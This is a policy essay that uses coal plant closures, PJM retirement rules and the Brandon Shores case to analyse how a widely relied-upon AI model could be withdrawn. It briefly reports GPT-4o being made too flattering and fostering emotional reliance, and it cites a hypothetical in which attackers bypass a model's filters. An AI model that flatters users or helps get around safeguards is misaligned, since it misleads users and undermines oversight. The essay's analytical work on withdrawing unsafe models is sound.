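# What coal plant closures show about withdrawing an AI system that society depends on

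## What it means to withdraw a system that people rely on

Withdrawing a system means ending its use while it still works and its users still want it. Electricity companies and governments do this with coal-fired power plants, which supply steady power but emit carbon dioxide and pollutants that damage the heart and lungs. *Grid Reliability and U.S. Coal Fleet Attributes* (Erten, Taylor and Choueiki, 2025), a briefing for state utility regulators, reports that coal's share of electricity generation in the United States fell from over 54 percent in 1990 to 16 percent in 2023. So a country can give up most of a technology that its economy once depended on, but this took more than thirty years, and many plants stayed open past the closing dates their owners had announced.

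Artificial intelligence (AI) could pose the same problem and leave less time to solve it. Suppose banks, hospitals, software firms and government offices have all built their work around one AI model, and its developer or a regulator then finds it unsafe. Could the developer or regulator withdraw it in time?

Withdrawing a system that people rely on requires three abilities that are easy to confuse. Someone must be technically able to stop the system, someone must have the legal authority to order the stop, and the people who relied on the system must be able, in practice, to live without it.

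Operators usually have the technical ability to shut a system down when its equipment is in a known place. Coal plant operators routinely shut units down for maintenance, and an AI company that runs a model on its own servers can stop answering requests. Legal authority exists but is patchier. Under Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it. Under Article 83, national authorities can ban or recall a high-risk AI system if its provider doesn't correct certain formal faults, such as a missing declaration of conformity.

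A government can also legally require a system to keep running. Section 202(c) of the US Federal Power Act gives the Energy Department broad discretion to order almost any temporary change in how the electricity system operates, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act*. Since 2025 the department has used these emergency orders to keep plants open, including the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan, over the objections of the States of Minnesota and Illinois (2025).

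An organization can lose the practical ability to withdraw an AI system while keeping the technical and legal ability to do so. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a study of how AI could lead to catastrophe, describes how an organization may keep its authority over a system and physical access to it, yet find it increasingly hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative. The paper divides the capacity to intervene into six factors: locating the dangerous process, observing it, isolating its parts, having authority, the degree to which important functions depend on the system, and the amount of independent capacity that could take over. Sienicki and Sienicki don't quantify these factors, and they support their account of dependence with reasoning rather than cases. They think organizations can avoid this loss of practical ability if they keep human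 expertise and rehearse the switch to an alternative. Coal plants provide cases of such dependence, and the rules they fall under produce extensive records.

### How a coal plant retires

Retirement is the planned, permanent closure of a plant. The procedure varies by region. A good example is the one used by PJM Interconnection, the grid operator for a territory that runs from New Jersey to Illinois. PJM balances supply and demand on the power network and studies whether a plant can close.

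The owner first sends PJM a notice giving the date it wants to stop and saying whether it plans to retire the unit or mothball it. PJM's *Generation Deactivations* defines mothballing as shutting a unit for a set period and then bringing it back. Until 2025 an owner had to give only 90 days' notice, under rules that had hardly changed in twenty years. PJM expected more closures and wanted more time to study them, so its *Proposed Tariff Revisions for Generator Deactivation* (2025) asked for 12 months. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) agreed, and the change took effect on May 5, 2025, according to PJM's *MC Legal Report* (2025). An owner who gives notice in February 2027 can now close no earlier than April 2028, compared with July 2027 under the old rule. An owner may close sooner if the unit fails catastrophically, or if a state or federal regulator orders it to close with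 too little time left for a full year's notice.

PJM then studies how the grid would perform without the plant. It has 60 days from the end of each quarter to study that quarter's notices together. With the companies that own the power lines, it models the network, looks for violations of its reliability standards and lists the upgrades that would fix them. According to PJM's *Generation Deactivation Education* (2025), it publishes the upgrades with their cost and construction schedule, and says whether it needs the plant to keep running until they are built. A separate market monitor checks whether the closure would give any company too much power over prices.

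The replacement comes next, and it may be either a power line or a power plant. If the owner's closing date arrives before the upgrades are ready, PJM can ask the owner to keep the plant open in return for payment, under a must-run contract. PJM has no authority to order a plant to keep operating. It once proposed a rule that would have let it "require" generators to stay, but FERC struck out that language.

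New generating capacity takes longer. According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Accepts PJM's Replacement Generation Interconnection Process* (2026), a developer who wants to take over a retiring plant's grid connection in PJM must apply within a year of the closure. The developer must also generally plan to be running within three years of the closure or four years of the application, depending on the case. The old plant can therefore be gone for years before the new one starts, while the rest of the grid supplies the missing power. Kentucky, by contrast, normally requires a utility to have the replacement built, permitted and in operation before it retires a coal, oil or gas plant, Erten and colleagues report.

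The final step is the closing date, when an owner in PJM may shut the plant whatever the study found. Often, though, the date moves or the owner reconsiders. Of the 46 entries in PJM's *Generator Deactivation Notices* as of March 2026, eight include a letter from the owner withdrawing the notice. Others include a postponement, an extension or a reactivation, and one includes a federal emergency order. The list mixes coal plants with batteries, gas turbines and landfill-gas generators, so it can't show how often planned coal closures are delayed or cancelled. It does suggest that owners treat a notice as a statement of intent.

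### How an AI model reaches its users, and how it leaves

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The developers of the strongest models mostly keep the weights to themselves, on servers that they or a cloud company operate. A person sends a request to those servers by typing into an app, and another company's software can send one through an application programming interface (API), a channel that lets one program use another. The servers run the model on the request and return an answer. Other firms build products on the API, such as a tutoring service or a tool for answering customers' complaints, and the people who use those products may not know which model they are using.

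Retiring a model that runs this way is administratively simple. *Model deprecations*, the schedule Anthropic keeps for customers who use its Claude models, lists four states. An active model has full support, and a legacy model gets no more updates. When Anthropic deprecates a model, it names a replacement and sets a retirement date, at least 60 days ahead for a publicly released model. Requests to a retired model fail. Anthropic gave notice for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on September 30, 2026, recommended Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the replacement, and retired the old model on November 30. Claude Opus 4.5 is due to retire on January 22, 2027. Some older models had about six months' notice.

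Anthropic does not set every retirement date. Amazon's Bedrock service and the version of the models that Google manages on its own cloud keep their own schedules. Anthropic's process also has no step comparable to PJM's study, to assess what would happen if many customers' applications failed in the same week. Anthropic advises customers to test their applications on the new model well before the old one is retired, but each customer does this alone, if at all.

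Anthropic retires old models to make way for new ones because the cost and complexity of offering models to the public grow roughly in line with the number on offer, as it explains in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025). It has promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, and it hopes to reopen access to some of them. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes the first model to go through the full process, in January 2026. By PJM's definitions, this process falls somewhere between retirement and mothballing. Anthropic chose the timing and had a better model ready, so we can learn little from these retirements about how it would cope if it had to withdraw its best model at short notice.

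### Four kinds of withdrawal

How hard a withdrawal is depends mostly on the quality of the substitute. The substitute is whatever takes over the work, whether that is another plant, another model, older software or people. We can separate four kinds of withdrawal on that basis.

Replacing a model with a successor is the mildest form of withdrawal. Users change the model's name in their software, run their tests and fix what breaks. Sonnet 4.5 was withdrawn this way. Replacing an unsafe model solves the problem only if the successor doesn't have the same fault, and a successor from the same developer, trained by similar methods, may well have it.

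A provider can restrict some uses of a system while keeping it running. It might bar a model from medical decisions, cut its access to the web or cap the number of requests. Users who relied on a restricted use need a substitute, while everyone else can continue as before. The hard part is deciding which uses to restrict and enforcing the restriction, since a provider often can't see what a product built on its API is for.

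In a temporary suspension, an AI company stops the system for everyone but intends to restore it. The closest equivalent in the power industry is mothballing a plant, although plant owners plan this and an AI company would probably be reacting to an emergency. People can get through a short suspension with overtime and old software. A suspension of unknown length is much harder to plan for, because hiring and retraining are worthwhile only if the system remains unavailable.

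A system is hardest to withdraw when it has no equal substitute, because its users must then keep working more slowly, at higher cost or less well. This could happen to a whole economy if the fault lay in something all the leading models shared, since switching to a competitor would not help. A single customer can face the same problem on a smaller scale, as the Pentagon did when it moved to stop using Claude.

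The ranking is rough, because a month's suspension of a model that hospitals use to check drug doses could do more damage than the permanent loss of a popular companion chatbot.

### An early plan for pulling a dangerous model

In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, set out five types of response for an AI company that discovers a danger after releasing a model. The company can block particular users, limit how often people use the model, remove capabilities or features, prohibit certain uses, or shut the model down, which might mean anything from taking it off the market to destroying it. They divided the work into four stages taken from cybersecurity: preparation, monitoring, execution, and recovery.

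O'Brien and colleagues paid attention to the users who lose access when a model is withdrawn. In one of their hypothetical cases, attackers learn to get around a model's filters and extract, among other things, a process for making airborne rabies. The company cuts off all access, and its safety-critical customers move to less capable systems or to human operators. The researchers wanted contracts to require that such fallbacks be arranged in advance wherever an interruption could cause serious harm.

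They also recognized that their evidence was limited. The two shutdowns they could point to were Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that lasted 16 hours, and Galactica, a Meta model that lasted three days. Neither was available long enough for anyone to build much on it, so the cases show that companies are technically able to withdraw a model but reveal almost nothing about whether they can do so in practice. In a footnote, they predicted that dependence would grow as more users adopted models for more sensitive work, and that customers, shareholders and possibly even regulators would then discourage companies from withdrawing them. They left open what concrete harm withdrawing a model would cause and which users would suffer most. They limited the plan to models whose developers control access, since nobody can recall weights that are already public.

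The framework is now three years old, and safety planning of this kind has since gained some legal backing. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a document explaining how its practices line up with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. The question about concrete harm has had less attention, and it is the one that coal plant closures can help answer.

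### Why coal is a useful comparison

An attempt to withdraw an AI system could stall because people doubt the danger, have nothing to use instead, or are taken by surprise. These problems affect coal closures much less. The harm from coal is well established, and the closures are planned. Earthjustice's *The Cost of Federal Mandates to Retain Fossil Burning Power Plants* argues that owners or state regulators had concluded that the plants now under federal orders were neither economic nor needed for reliability.

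Coal plants also have substitutes, but people still disagree about how good they are, even after decades of experience with every technology involved. According to an exhibit in Public Citizen's *Motion to Intervene and Request for Rehearing and Stay*, the savings from replacing coal with local solar power could pay for 137 gigawatts of four-hour batteries at 2021 prices. Earthjustice and Public Citizen are advocacy groups that oppose the federal orders, and the exhibit includes the caveat that reliability depends on the whole system, not on any one plant. The body that sets US reliability standards has repeatedly warned of possible shortages as coal and other fuel-burning plants close, and Erten and colleagues, whose work the Energy Department funded, give those warnings more weight.

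Many closures have still been delayed. If people miss a closure date they chose themselves, even when they know the harm and have alternatives, then removing a widely used AI system at short notice, on evidence its maker may dispute, should be harder. However, coal does its damage slowly, and officials seldom see one more year of operation as a disaster. An AI system that was visibly hurting people might frighten governments and companies into acting much faster than any utility has had to.

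## How users become tied to a system, and what that does to the case for withdrawal

Lock-in means that leaving a system is harder than staying with it, because people have built other things around it. Leaving gets harder as the system keeps running, often without anyone deciding that it should, and this is partly why owners and governments miss closing dates they chose themselves. Economists worked out the basic mechanism in the 1980s from cases like typewriter keyboards and railway tracks. It applies to coal plants and, with some changes, to AI models.

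### How a technology gets locked in

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) imagined an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. Drivers don't care which side wins, but each side becomes better to drive on as more people choose it. If one side happens to get far enough ahead, everyone else joins it. After that, paying a few drivers to switch would achieve nothing, because they would be driving into oncoming traffic.

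Economists say a technology has increasing returns when each new adopter makes it more valuable to the next. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, analyzed a market where buyers choose between such technologies. Puffert's encyclopedia article, *Path Dependence*, gives a numerical example. Half the buyers start out valuing technology A at 10 and technology B at 8, and the other half start out with the reverse. Each technology gains one point of value for every ten people who have already bought it. At first people buy the one they started out preferring, and the lead varies at random. Once A is more than 20 buyers ahead, even the people who started out preferring B get more from A, and nobody buys B again.

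The winner can also be the worse technology. In a second version, A starts at 10 points and gains one for every ten buyers, while B starts at 4 and gains three. Every buyer chooses A because it is worth more at the time. After 90 sales, A is worth 19 to the next buyer, while B, with no buyers, is still worth 4. If those 90 people had all bought B, it would be worth 31. A government would now have to offer a subsidy of more than 15 points to get the next buyer to choose B, which is why Arthur thought ordinary taxes and subsidies would struggle to undo lock-in.

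Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, two economists who criticized this work, argued that people can often see such a trap coming. The owner of B could sell at a loss early on and earn the money back later. If nobody does so, escaping may cost more than it would gain. Puffert replies that foresight is usually poor with new products. That seems right, and foresight is especially poor when the problem is a safety fault that nobody knew about at the time of purchase. Liebowitz and Margolis make a better point about ownership, which is that Arthur assumed nobody owned or promoted the competing technologies. AI models have owners, and a developer that wants its customers on a newer model can make the move cheap.

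Lock-in can also outlast every piece of the original equipment. Most of the world's railways use a track width that the engineer George Stephenson carried over from horse-drawn coal carts near Newcastle. The width persisted because new trains had to fit existing track and new track had to fit existing trains. AI models are replaced much faster than trains, so users may be more tied to a provider, or to having a model at all, than to any one model.

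### Coal, and the trouble with finding out late

Unruh (2000), in *Understanding carbon lock-in*, extended the idea of lock-in from technologies to the institutions around them. In his account of American electricity, regulators approve a new power plant, and the larger system makes power cheaper and more reliable. Customers connect and inventors find new uses for electricity, so demand rises and regulators approve another plant. Universities train engineers for this system, and unions and trade associations form to defend it. Government policy makes the plants a nearly risk-free investment. Regulators prefer familiar technology because they could lose their jobs over a blackout. By the time anyone proposes to close a coal plant, many people have arranged their work around it. Unruh described this process but did not measure it. He also thought lock-in could delay a replacement but not prevent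 it, as happened with whale oil and canals. Coal's share of American power has fallen since he wrote, which fits that view.

In 1980 David Collingridge, who studied how societies control technology, described a problem of timing. People can control a technology in its early stages, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). The obstacles are partly political. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes how groups with an interest in a technology's survival gather around it and obstruct late attempts at control.

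Collingridge gave an example from energy planning that he called the hedging circle. Planners fear shortages, so they forecast high growth in demand and build for it. Consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more, so the forecast comes true. The planners conclude that they were right to build, and the country becomes more dependent on the one kind of plant the planners know how to order.

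Collingridge advised choosing technologies that let people correct mistakes cheaply. He favored many small units over a few large ones, low fixed costs, and keeping several options open, even if that meant losing some efficiency. Later writers complained that he drew too sharp a line between the early and late stages of a technology, and Genus and Stirling note that he never explained how to identify the people a technology affects or give them real influence. I don't think either complaint undermines the dilemma, which requires only that knowledge of harm and the cost of control tend to rise together.

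### How dependence raises the standard of proof

We can put the dilemma into numbers. Let p be the probability that a system causes a certain harm, H the size of that harm, and C the cost of doing without the system. Withdrawal pays when

p × H > C

or, put another way, when p is greater than C divided by H.

Suppose H is 100. When few people use the system, the loss from doing without it is 2, and withdrawal is worthwhile once the probability of harm passes 2 percent. A few years later, businesses have reorganized around the system and the loss is 20, so the probability has to pass 20 percent. The system is as dangerous as before, but anyone who wants to withdraw it needs much stronger evidence.

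Evidence usually improves with time, but that doesn't solve the problem if dependence grows too. The figures below are invented, and H is still 100.

| Year | Probability of harm, on the evidence so far | Cost of doing without the system | Probability needed for withdrawal to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2 | 2% |
| 2 | 5% | 8 | 8% |
| 3 | 15% | 20 | 20% |

Withdrawal isn't worthwhile in any of the three years, even though the evidence in year 3 is more than seven times as strong as what would have justified withdrawal in year 1. A sensible, honest regulator could still leave the system running in year 3, because the expected harm from keeping it is 15 and the loss from withdrawing it is 20. If people made a mistake, they made it earlier, when they let reliance grow without considering how much it would add to that loss.

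The formula is crude. For example, it holds H fixed, but a system with more users can usually do more damage. If the harm had also grown tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, the probability needed in year 3 would again be 2 percent. Dependence therefore raises the standard of proof only when the cost of withdrawal grows faster than the harm. For a catastrophe, the standard stays low regardless. With H at 10,000 and C at 20, a probability of 0.2 percent is enough. People would still argue about whether the probability was 0.2 percent or 0.02 percent, and those who depend on the system have a motive to prefer the lower estimate.

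The formula also holds only if withdrawal removes the danger. If the substitute has an even chance of having the same fault, withdrawal prevents only half the expected harm, so the 20 percent doubles to 40 percent.

Finally, C depends on how well people have prepared, and would be lower if staff could take over the work. Nobody has measured C for a leading AI model across a whole economy, but there is some evidence on its parts: the software built on a model, users' attachment to it, and the skills they may lose.

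### Software built on one model

An application that uses an AI model contains the model's name, instructions written for it (prompts) and code that relies on its answers having a certain form. All of this may need to change when the provider retires the model. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) looked at what developers do when this happens.

Kim searched GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and found 22,555 saved changes from 2024 to 2026, across 17,703 projects, whose descriptions mentioned a retired model or service from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Kim matched 5,139 of them to an official retirement, 3,933 of which involved models or services that had already shut down. Two researchers read a sample of 300 and judged that only 62 percent were real moves away from the retired model, so Kim corrected the estimates for the false matches.

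An estimated 82 percent of the migrations came after the shutdown date, when requests to the old model should already have been failing. The typical migration came 39 days late. Of the late ones, only 9 percent came within a week of shutdown and 27 percent within a month. Popular projects did no better than obscure ones. Experience did not seem to help much either. The 85 projects that went through two or more retirements were late 73 percent of the time, both on the first retirement and on later ones, though they made the later repairs sooner.

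The two readers classed only 40 percent of the real late changes as fixes to a live product. They classed 45 percent as planned changes with no mention of a failure, and 14 percent as tidying up lists of models. If we apply the 40 percent to Kim's overall estimate of 82 percent, about a third of all migrations fixed a live product after the deadline. That is less alarming than 82 percent, but still a lot for an event the provider had announced in advance.

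#### Does more notice help?

Providers differ in how much warning they promise. OpenAI gives at least six months for generally available models, three months for specialized versions and as little as two weeks for previews. Google publishes an earliest possible shutdown date for its main models and gives at least two weeks for previews. Anthropic gives at least 60 days, as already described.

Kim found that 89 percent of migrations from Anthropic's models, which had 60 to 114 days' notice, came after shutdown. OpenAI gave a year's notice before closing its Assistants API, a service for building AI assistants, and 13 percent of migrations came after shutdown. Kim estimates that making the notice period about 2.7 times as long cuts the odds of a late migration by roughly three quarters.

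I trust the direction of this result more than its size. The pattern is less consistent between those extremes. Two OpenAI preview models had almost the same notice, 181 and 183 days, yet 59 percent of changes were late for one and 97 percent for the other. Leaving the Assistants API also required developers to rewrite code rather than change a name, which Kim suggests may have pushed them to plan ahead. The service had been closed for only about a month when Kim gathered the data, so many late migrations hadn't happened yet. If they arrive at the same pace as in the rest of the sample, the 13 percent will rise to a little over a third, still far below 89 percent.

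A shutdown date that moves seems to have little effect on when developers switch models. In early March 2026, Google postponed the shutdown of Gemini 2.0 Flash from March 31 to June 1. From February through July, developers moved off the model at a steady rate of 23 to 29 changes a week, with no rush before either date or surge afterward. By contrast, in the week after three of Anthropic's short-notice shutdowns, fixes ran at 25 times their earlier weekly rate. Kim can't tell whether Google switched the model off gradually or whether fewer of these projects depended on it. This is one case, but it bears on the choice between firm and soft dates, including dates that governments write into law.

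#### How hard the switch is

Most of the repairs were small. In 78 percent of cases the application only sent prompts to a model, and the typical migration added six lines of code. Applications whose model used tools or acted as an agent needed 63 lines, and those that searched a store of documents needed 155. Applications built on a fine-tuned model, one the customer had trained further on its own data, needed 693, because the extra training doesn't carry over to a new model.

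Developers could have made switching models even easier. In 94 percent of migrations, they had to edit the program itself rather than a settings file. Only 3 percent of migrations were in software that already sent its requests through a layer designed to make models interchangeable, and 70 percent of those were late too. The main obstacle for most of these projects seems to have been that nobody was keeping track of the deadlines, which is much easier to fix than a missing power line.

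Switching models may cause problems that the small number of lines doesn't reflect. A new model can give worse answers to prompts written for the old one, and few developers appear to check. Only 8 percent of the changes altered a prompt, and 4.5 percent of the descriptions mentioned a set of tests. Some failures went unnoticed because the software masked them. After one model was retired, an app for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. Software that checks invoices or medical records could fail in the same way, with more serious consequences.

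The most worrying result for a safety withdrawal is that only 8 percent of migrations with a named destination were to another provider. Around 70 percent stayed with the company that had retired the model, usually taking the successor it recommended, and another 16 percent added a second provider alongside the first. Staying is sensible when a company retires a model because it is old, but it leaves most customers exposed if the successor shares the old model's fault.

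Kim sampled only public code, which leaves out most of the software that banks, hospitals and governments run. Large companies may track retirement dates more carefully, or they may have more forgotten software. Kim also couldn't see projects that changed models without saying so, or those whose owners abandoned them when the model disappeared. Nobody assigned notice periods at random, so other differences between the providers' customers could explain part of the gap.

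Kim reports one further dependence without interpreting it. An AI coding assistant is credited as co-author on 43 percent of the matched changes. If a developer or regulator had to withdraw the model behind a popular assistant, many programmers would lose the tool they use for this kind of repair in the week they needed it.

### Attachment to a particular model

People who talk to a model every day can become attached to it, and a higher benchmark score doesn't then make another model a good substitute. OpenAI learned this with GPT-4o, which it released in May 2024 and used as the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and removed it from ChatGPT, but brought it back after users protested. The company later acknowledged that some people had needed more time to move their work and that some preferred the older model's conversational style.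 It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 public X posts with the hashtag #keep4o from August 2025 to March 2026. Wu used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to sort them by theme, reason and demand. The users' reasons included the value of a relationship built over long use, doubts about whether the replacement was adequate, and objections to how OpenAI had made the decision. Wu concludes that a newer version of a model does not necessarily serve users as an effective replacement for the old one.

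We can't tell from the posts how common such feelings were, because people who use a protest hashtag already object, and one person can write hundreds of posts. But the episode does show that user opposition can lead a company to reverse a removal, even when the company owns the model, has a newer one ready and faces no legal obstacle.

Some of what users valued may also have been what OpenAI considered unhealthy. In April 2025 the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering. It later listed less "emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. A member of its technical staff publicly called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model," meaning one whose behavior didn't match what its makers should want. A coal plant's customers aren't attached to the smoke, and most would never notice which plant supplied their power. With a companionable AI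 model, the trait that users like can also be the fault, so a safer substitute will seem worse to the people who are most attached.

This attachment adds to C in the formula, and the loss users feel is real. Banks (2024), whose study Wu summarizes, found that when the companion service Soulmate AI shut down, some users described the loss as a death. But attached users also object loudly, and a company deciding whether to withdraw a model will hear from them long before it hears from anyone the model might harm.

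### Skills that people may lose

If people stop doing a task because AI does it, they may later be unable to resume it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor searches.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centers that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centers then randomly assigned examinations to be done with or without AI, according to their date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. The same 19 doctors performed both sets, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

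Before the system arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations. After it arrived, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of the 648 examinations they did without AI. The drop was 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained when the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. Marcin Romańczyk, one of the lead researchers, said the result was a surprise and suggested that overreliance on AI was part of the explanation, according to Fortune (2025).

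With AI switched on, the same centers found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations. If we take the figures at face value, a hospital manager who compared examinations with and without AI in early 2022 would have seen 25.3 percent against 22.4 and concluded that withdrawing the system would harm patients, even though the doctors had done at least as well before they had it. Withdrawing a system can therefore do harm even if the system never improved results, because people have got worse at working without it.

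The figures are uncertain for several reasons. The doctors weren't blinded, and the before-and-after comparison wasn't randomized. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, in the middle of the study, and the centers used the freed time to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the two groups of patients may have differed in ways that age and sex don't capture. The largest declines came at the two centers that had started with the highest detection rates, as we would expect if those rates had been partly luck. The number of advanced adenomas, which matter most for cancer, barely changed per examination.

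Other doctors also questioned the interpretation. In a letter published under the study's title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggested that doctors who can rely on AI to spot growths may shift their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. They thought this shift was unsafe only if hospitals failed to preserve the skills doctors need when AI is absent or wrong, and they recommended regular practice with the system turned off. Budzyń and two colleagues replied that they had meant only to generate hypotheses, but they pointed to similar findings about airline pilots who rely heavily on automation.

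A later trial in Norway found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more. For the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3 percent before AI and 27.2 percent after its removal. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 percent to 39.5 percent with AI and was 36.3 percent after its removal. In neither group was the difference between the rates before AI and after its removal statistically significant.

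The Norwegian trial is the better guide to withdrawal because its doctors stopped using the system altogether, while the Polish doctors kept alternating between days with AI and days without. But it is also inconclusive. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase. Among the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a 24 percent fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12 percent rise. The Polish estimate was a 31 percent fall in the odds of finding an adenoma, so a loss that large looks unlikely in Norway, but a smaller one could have gone undetected.

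I think the two studies together are weak evidence that experienced doctors lose skill within a few months. They are even weaker evidence about what would happen if AI were withdrawn after ten years of use. Every doctor in the Norwegian trial had performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the first phase began. Neither study included anyone who had learned the job with AI from the first day, and such a person would have no earlier skill to fall back on.

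## How a grid is tested before a plant closes, and what a similar test for AI would measure

Before a power plant closes, engineers calculate whether the grid can manage without it, because testing this directly could black out a city. They check whether the remaining plants and power lines could meet demand on the worst day they expect. If not, they can calculate the size and location of the shortfall and estimate when new equipment could cover it. A regulator could do a similar calculation before withdrawing an AI model, although some of the figures would be much harder to get. A hospital can also test the effect directly by switching its AI system off for a day and seeing how its doctors manage.

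### The reserve margin

The calculation starts with peak demand, the most electricity that forecasters expect people to use at one moment, usually in a heat wave or a cold spell. Engineers then add up what each plant can reliably deliver at that peak. This is less than the plant's maximum output, because coal units break down and a solar farm contributes little if demand peaks after sunset.

The reserve margin is the capacity above expected peak demand, as a percentage of that peak. It covers breakdowns and forecasts that turn out too low. Suppose the peak is 10,000 megawatts (MW) and the grid operator requires a margin of 15 percent. The grid then needs

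10,000 × 1.15 = 11,500 MW.

For example, a grid with a peak demand of 10,000 MW and a required margin of 15 percent needs 11,500 MW of reliable capacity. It has 11,600 MW, a margin of 16 percent, and an owner wants to close a plant that reliably supplies 400 MW. That would leave 11,200 MW, a margin of 12 percent, so 300 MW of reliable capacity must be added before the plant closes. If the replacement is a wind farm that counts for only a fifth of its maximum output, it must have a maximum output of 1,500 MW.

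With a reserve margin of 12 percent, the grid would still have 1,200 MW more than the forecast peak, but the risk of blackouts would be higher than its operator normally accepts. A government might reasonably accept that risk for a year if the plant were harmful enough. The reserve margin can't show whether it should, because the calculation leaves out the harm the plant does.

PJM does this overall check mostly through auctions, separately from the study of any one closure. The D.C. Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, explains that PJM keeps buying promises of capacity until they cover projected demand. It normally holds the main auction three years ahead. The auction for the year beginning in June 2028 left PJM 6,831 MW short, according to the American Public Power Association (2026), and PJM has proposed a separate purchase of new capacity to fill the gap. Any closure while the whole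 region is short makes the shortage worse.

### When a surplus plant can't close

A grid with plenty of capacity may still be unable to deliver power to the people who need it. Suppose the same grid has 12,500 MW of reliable capacity. Closing the 400 MW plant would leave 12,100 MW, 600 MW more than required, so the plant looks surplus.

But the plant stands in a city where demand peaks at 2,000 MW. The power lines into the city can carry 1,200 MW, and the other plants inside it supply 600 MW. Closing the 400 MW plant would cut the city's maximum supply from 2,200 MW to 1,800 MW, leaving it 200 MW short at the peak while plants elsewhere stood idle. Another power station at the far end of the grid wouldn't help, because the lines into the city would already be full. The city would need a new line, local generation, batteries or lower demand.

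Real studies are more complicated, because electricity spreads over many lines at once. Engineers model the flow on each line, then repeat the calculation with a line or a plant out of service. They look for thermal violations, where a line carries more current than it can without overheating, and voltage violations, where the voltage moves outside the range equipment tolerates. A plant also helps hold up the voltage around it, so importing the same number of megawatts from far away may not fully replace it.

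### Brandon Shores

Maryland's last coal plant, Brandon Shores, has this problem. It is south of Baltimore and has two units with a combined capacity of 1,273 MW. In 2020 its owner, Talen Energy, agreed with the Sierra Club, an environmental group, to stop burning coal there by the end of 2025, according to PJM (2024).

Talen notified PJM on April 6, 2023, that it wanted to close Brandon Shores by June 1, 2025. That was almost 26 months' notice, far more than the 90 days then required, but it wasn't enough. In October 2023 Talen also gave notice for two units with another 702 MW at Wagner, an oil-burning plant next door.

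In July 2023 PJM presented the reliability problems that closing Brandon Shores would cause and the power-line upgrades that would fix them. The upgrades would take until December 2028, three and a half years after Talen planned to close the plant. FERC's *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions Subject to Condition* (2025) confirms that owners in PJM may close a plant anyway, but Talen chose to keep Brandon Shores open under a must-run contract.

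The parties then spent about a year arguing about the price. Talen asked for $215.8 million a year for the two plants. FERC's trial staff calculated that $97.3 million would cover the cost. Talen, PJM, Maryland's utility regulator and several power companies settled on $180 million, of which $145 million was for Brandon Shores. Talen also listed the Sierra Club among those who had agreed to the terms. FERC approved the settlement on May 1, 2025, a month before the plants were due to close. The contract runs to May 31, 2029.

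The Maryland Office of People's Counsel, a state agency that represents household customers, opposed the price, which it thought was nearly double the fair one, but it didn't want the plants to close. In February 2025 it had urged PJM to ask for an emergency order to keep them running if FERC rejected the settlement, according to a reply from PJM's chair, Takahashi (2025). So the agency couldn't credibly threaten to do without the plants.

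#### The second extension

The 2029 date has already moved. In *Brandon Shores 1&2 and Wagner 3&4 Deactivation and RMR Discussion* (Sims, 2026), a PJM planning manager listed nine power-line projects or groups of projects that the grid needed before the plants could close. Seven had completion dates after the contract's end. In a letter the next day, *Formal Request for Extension of RMR CORS Term* (Bryson, 2026), PJM asked Talen to keep the plants open until May 31, 2031. FERC approved the extension in August, according to *FERC Approves Brandon Shores and Wagner Plant's RMR Extension* (Sierra Club, 2026). One of the lines on the list isn't due until December 2031, seven months after the new end date, so the plants may need another extension.

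PJM's *Proposal to Extend Rules to Recognize Certain RMR Resources as Capacity* (2026) cites trouble buying land, getting permits and obtaining equipment, and also says that PJM had added more lines to the plan. The added lines seem to matter more, because the upgrades that PJM identified when Talen gave notice are still due in December 2028, five months before the contract was supposed to end. *OPC asks federal regulators to reject cost proposal*, from the Maryland Office of People's Counsel, points out that in 2023 PJM had considered the original projects sufficient for Brandon Shores to retire. It attributes the change to forecast demand from data centers, nearly all of them outside the Baltimore area. PJM's spokesman gave a similar explanation in Condon's *Maryland's last coal plant likely to get another extension* (2026), citing "unprecedented" growth in demand and requests to close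 other plants.

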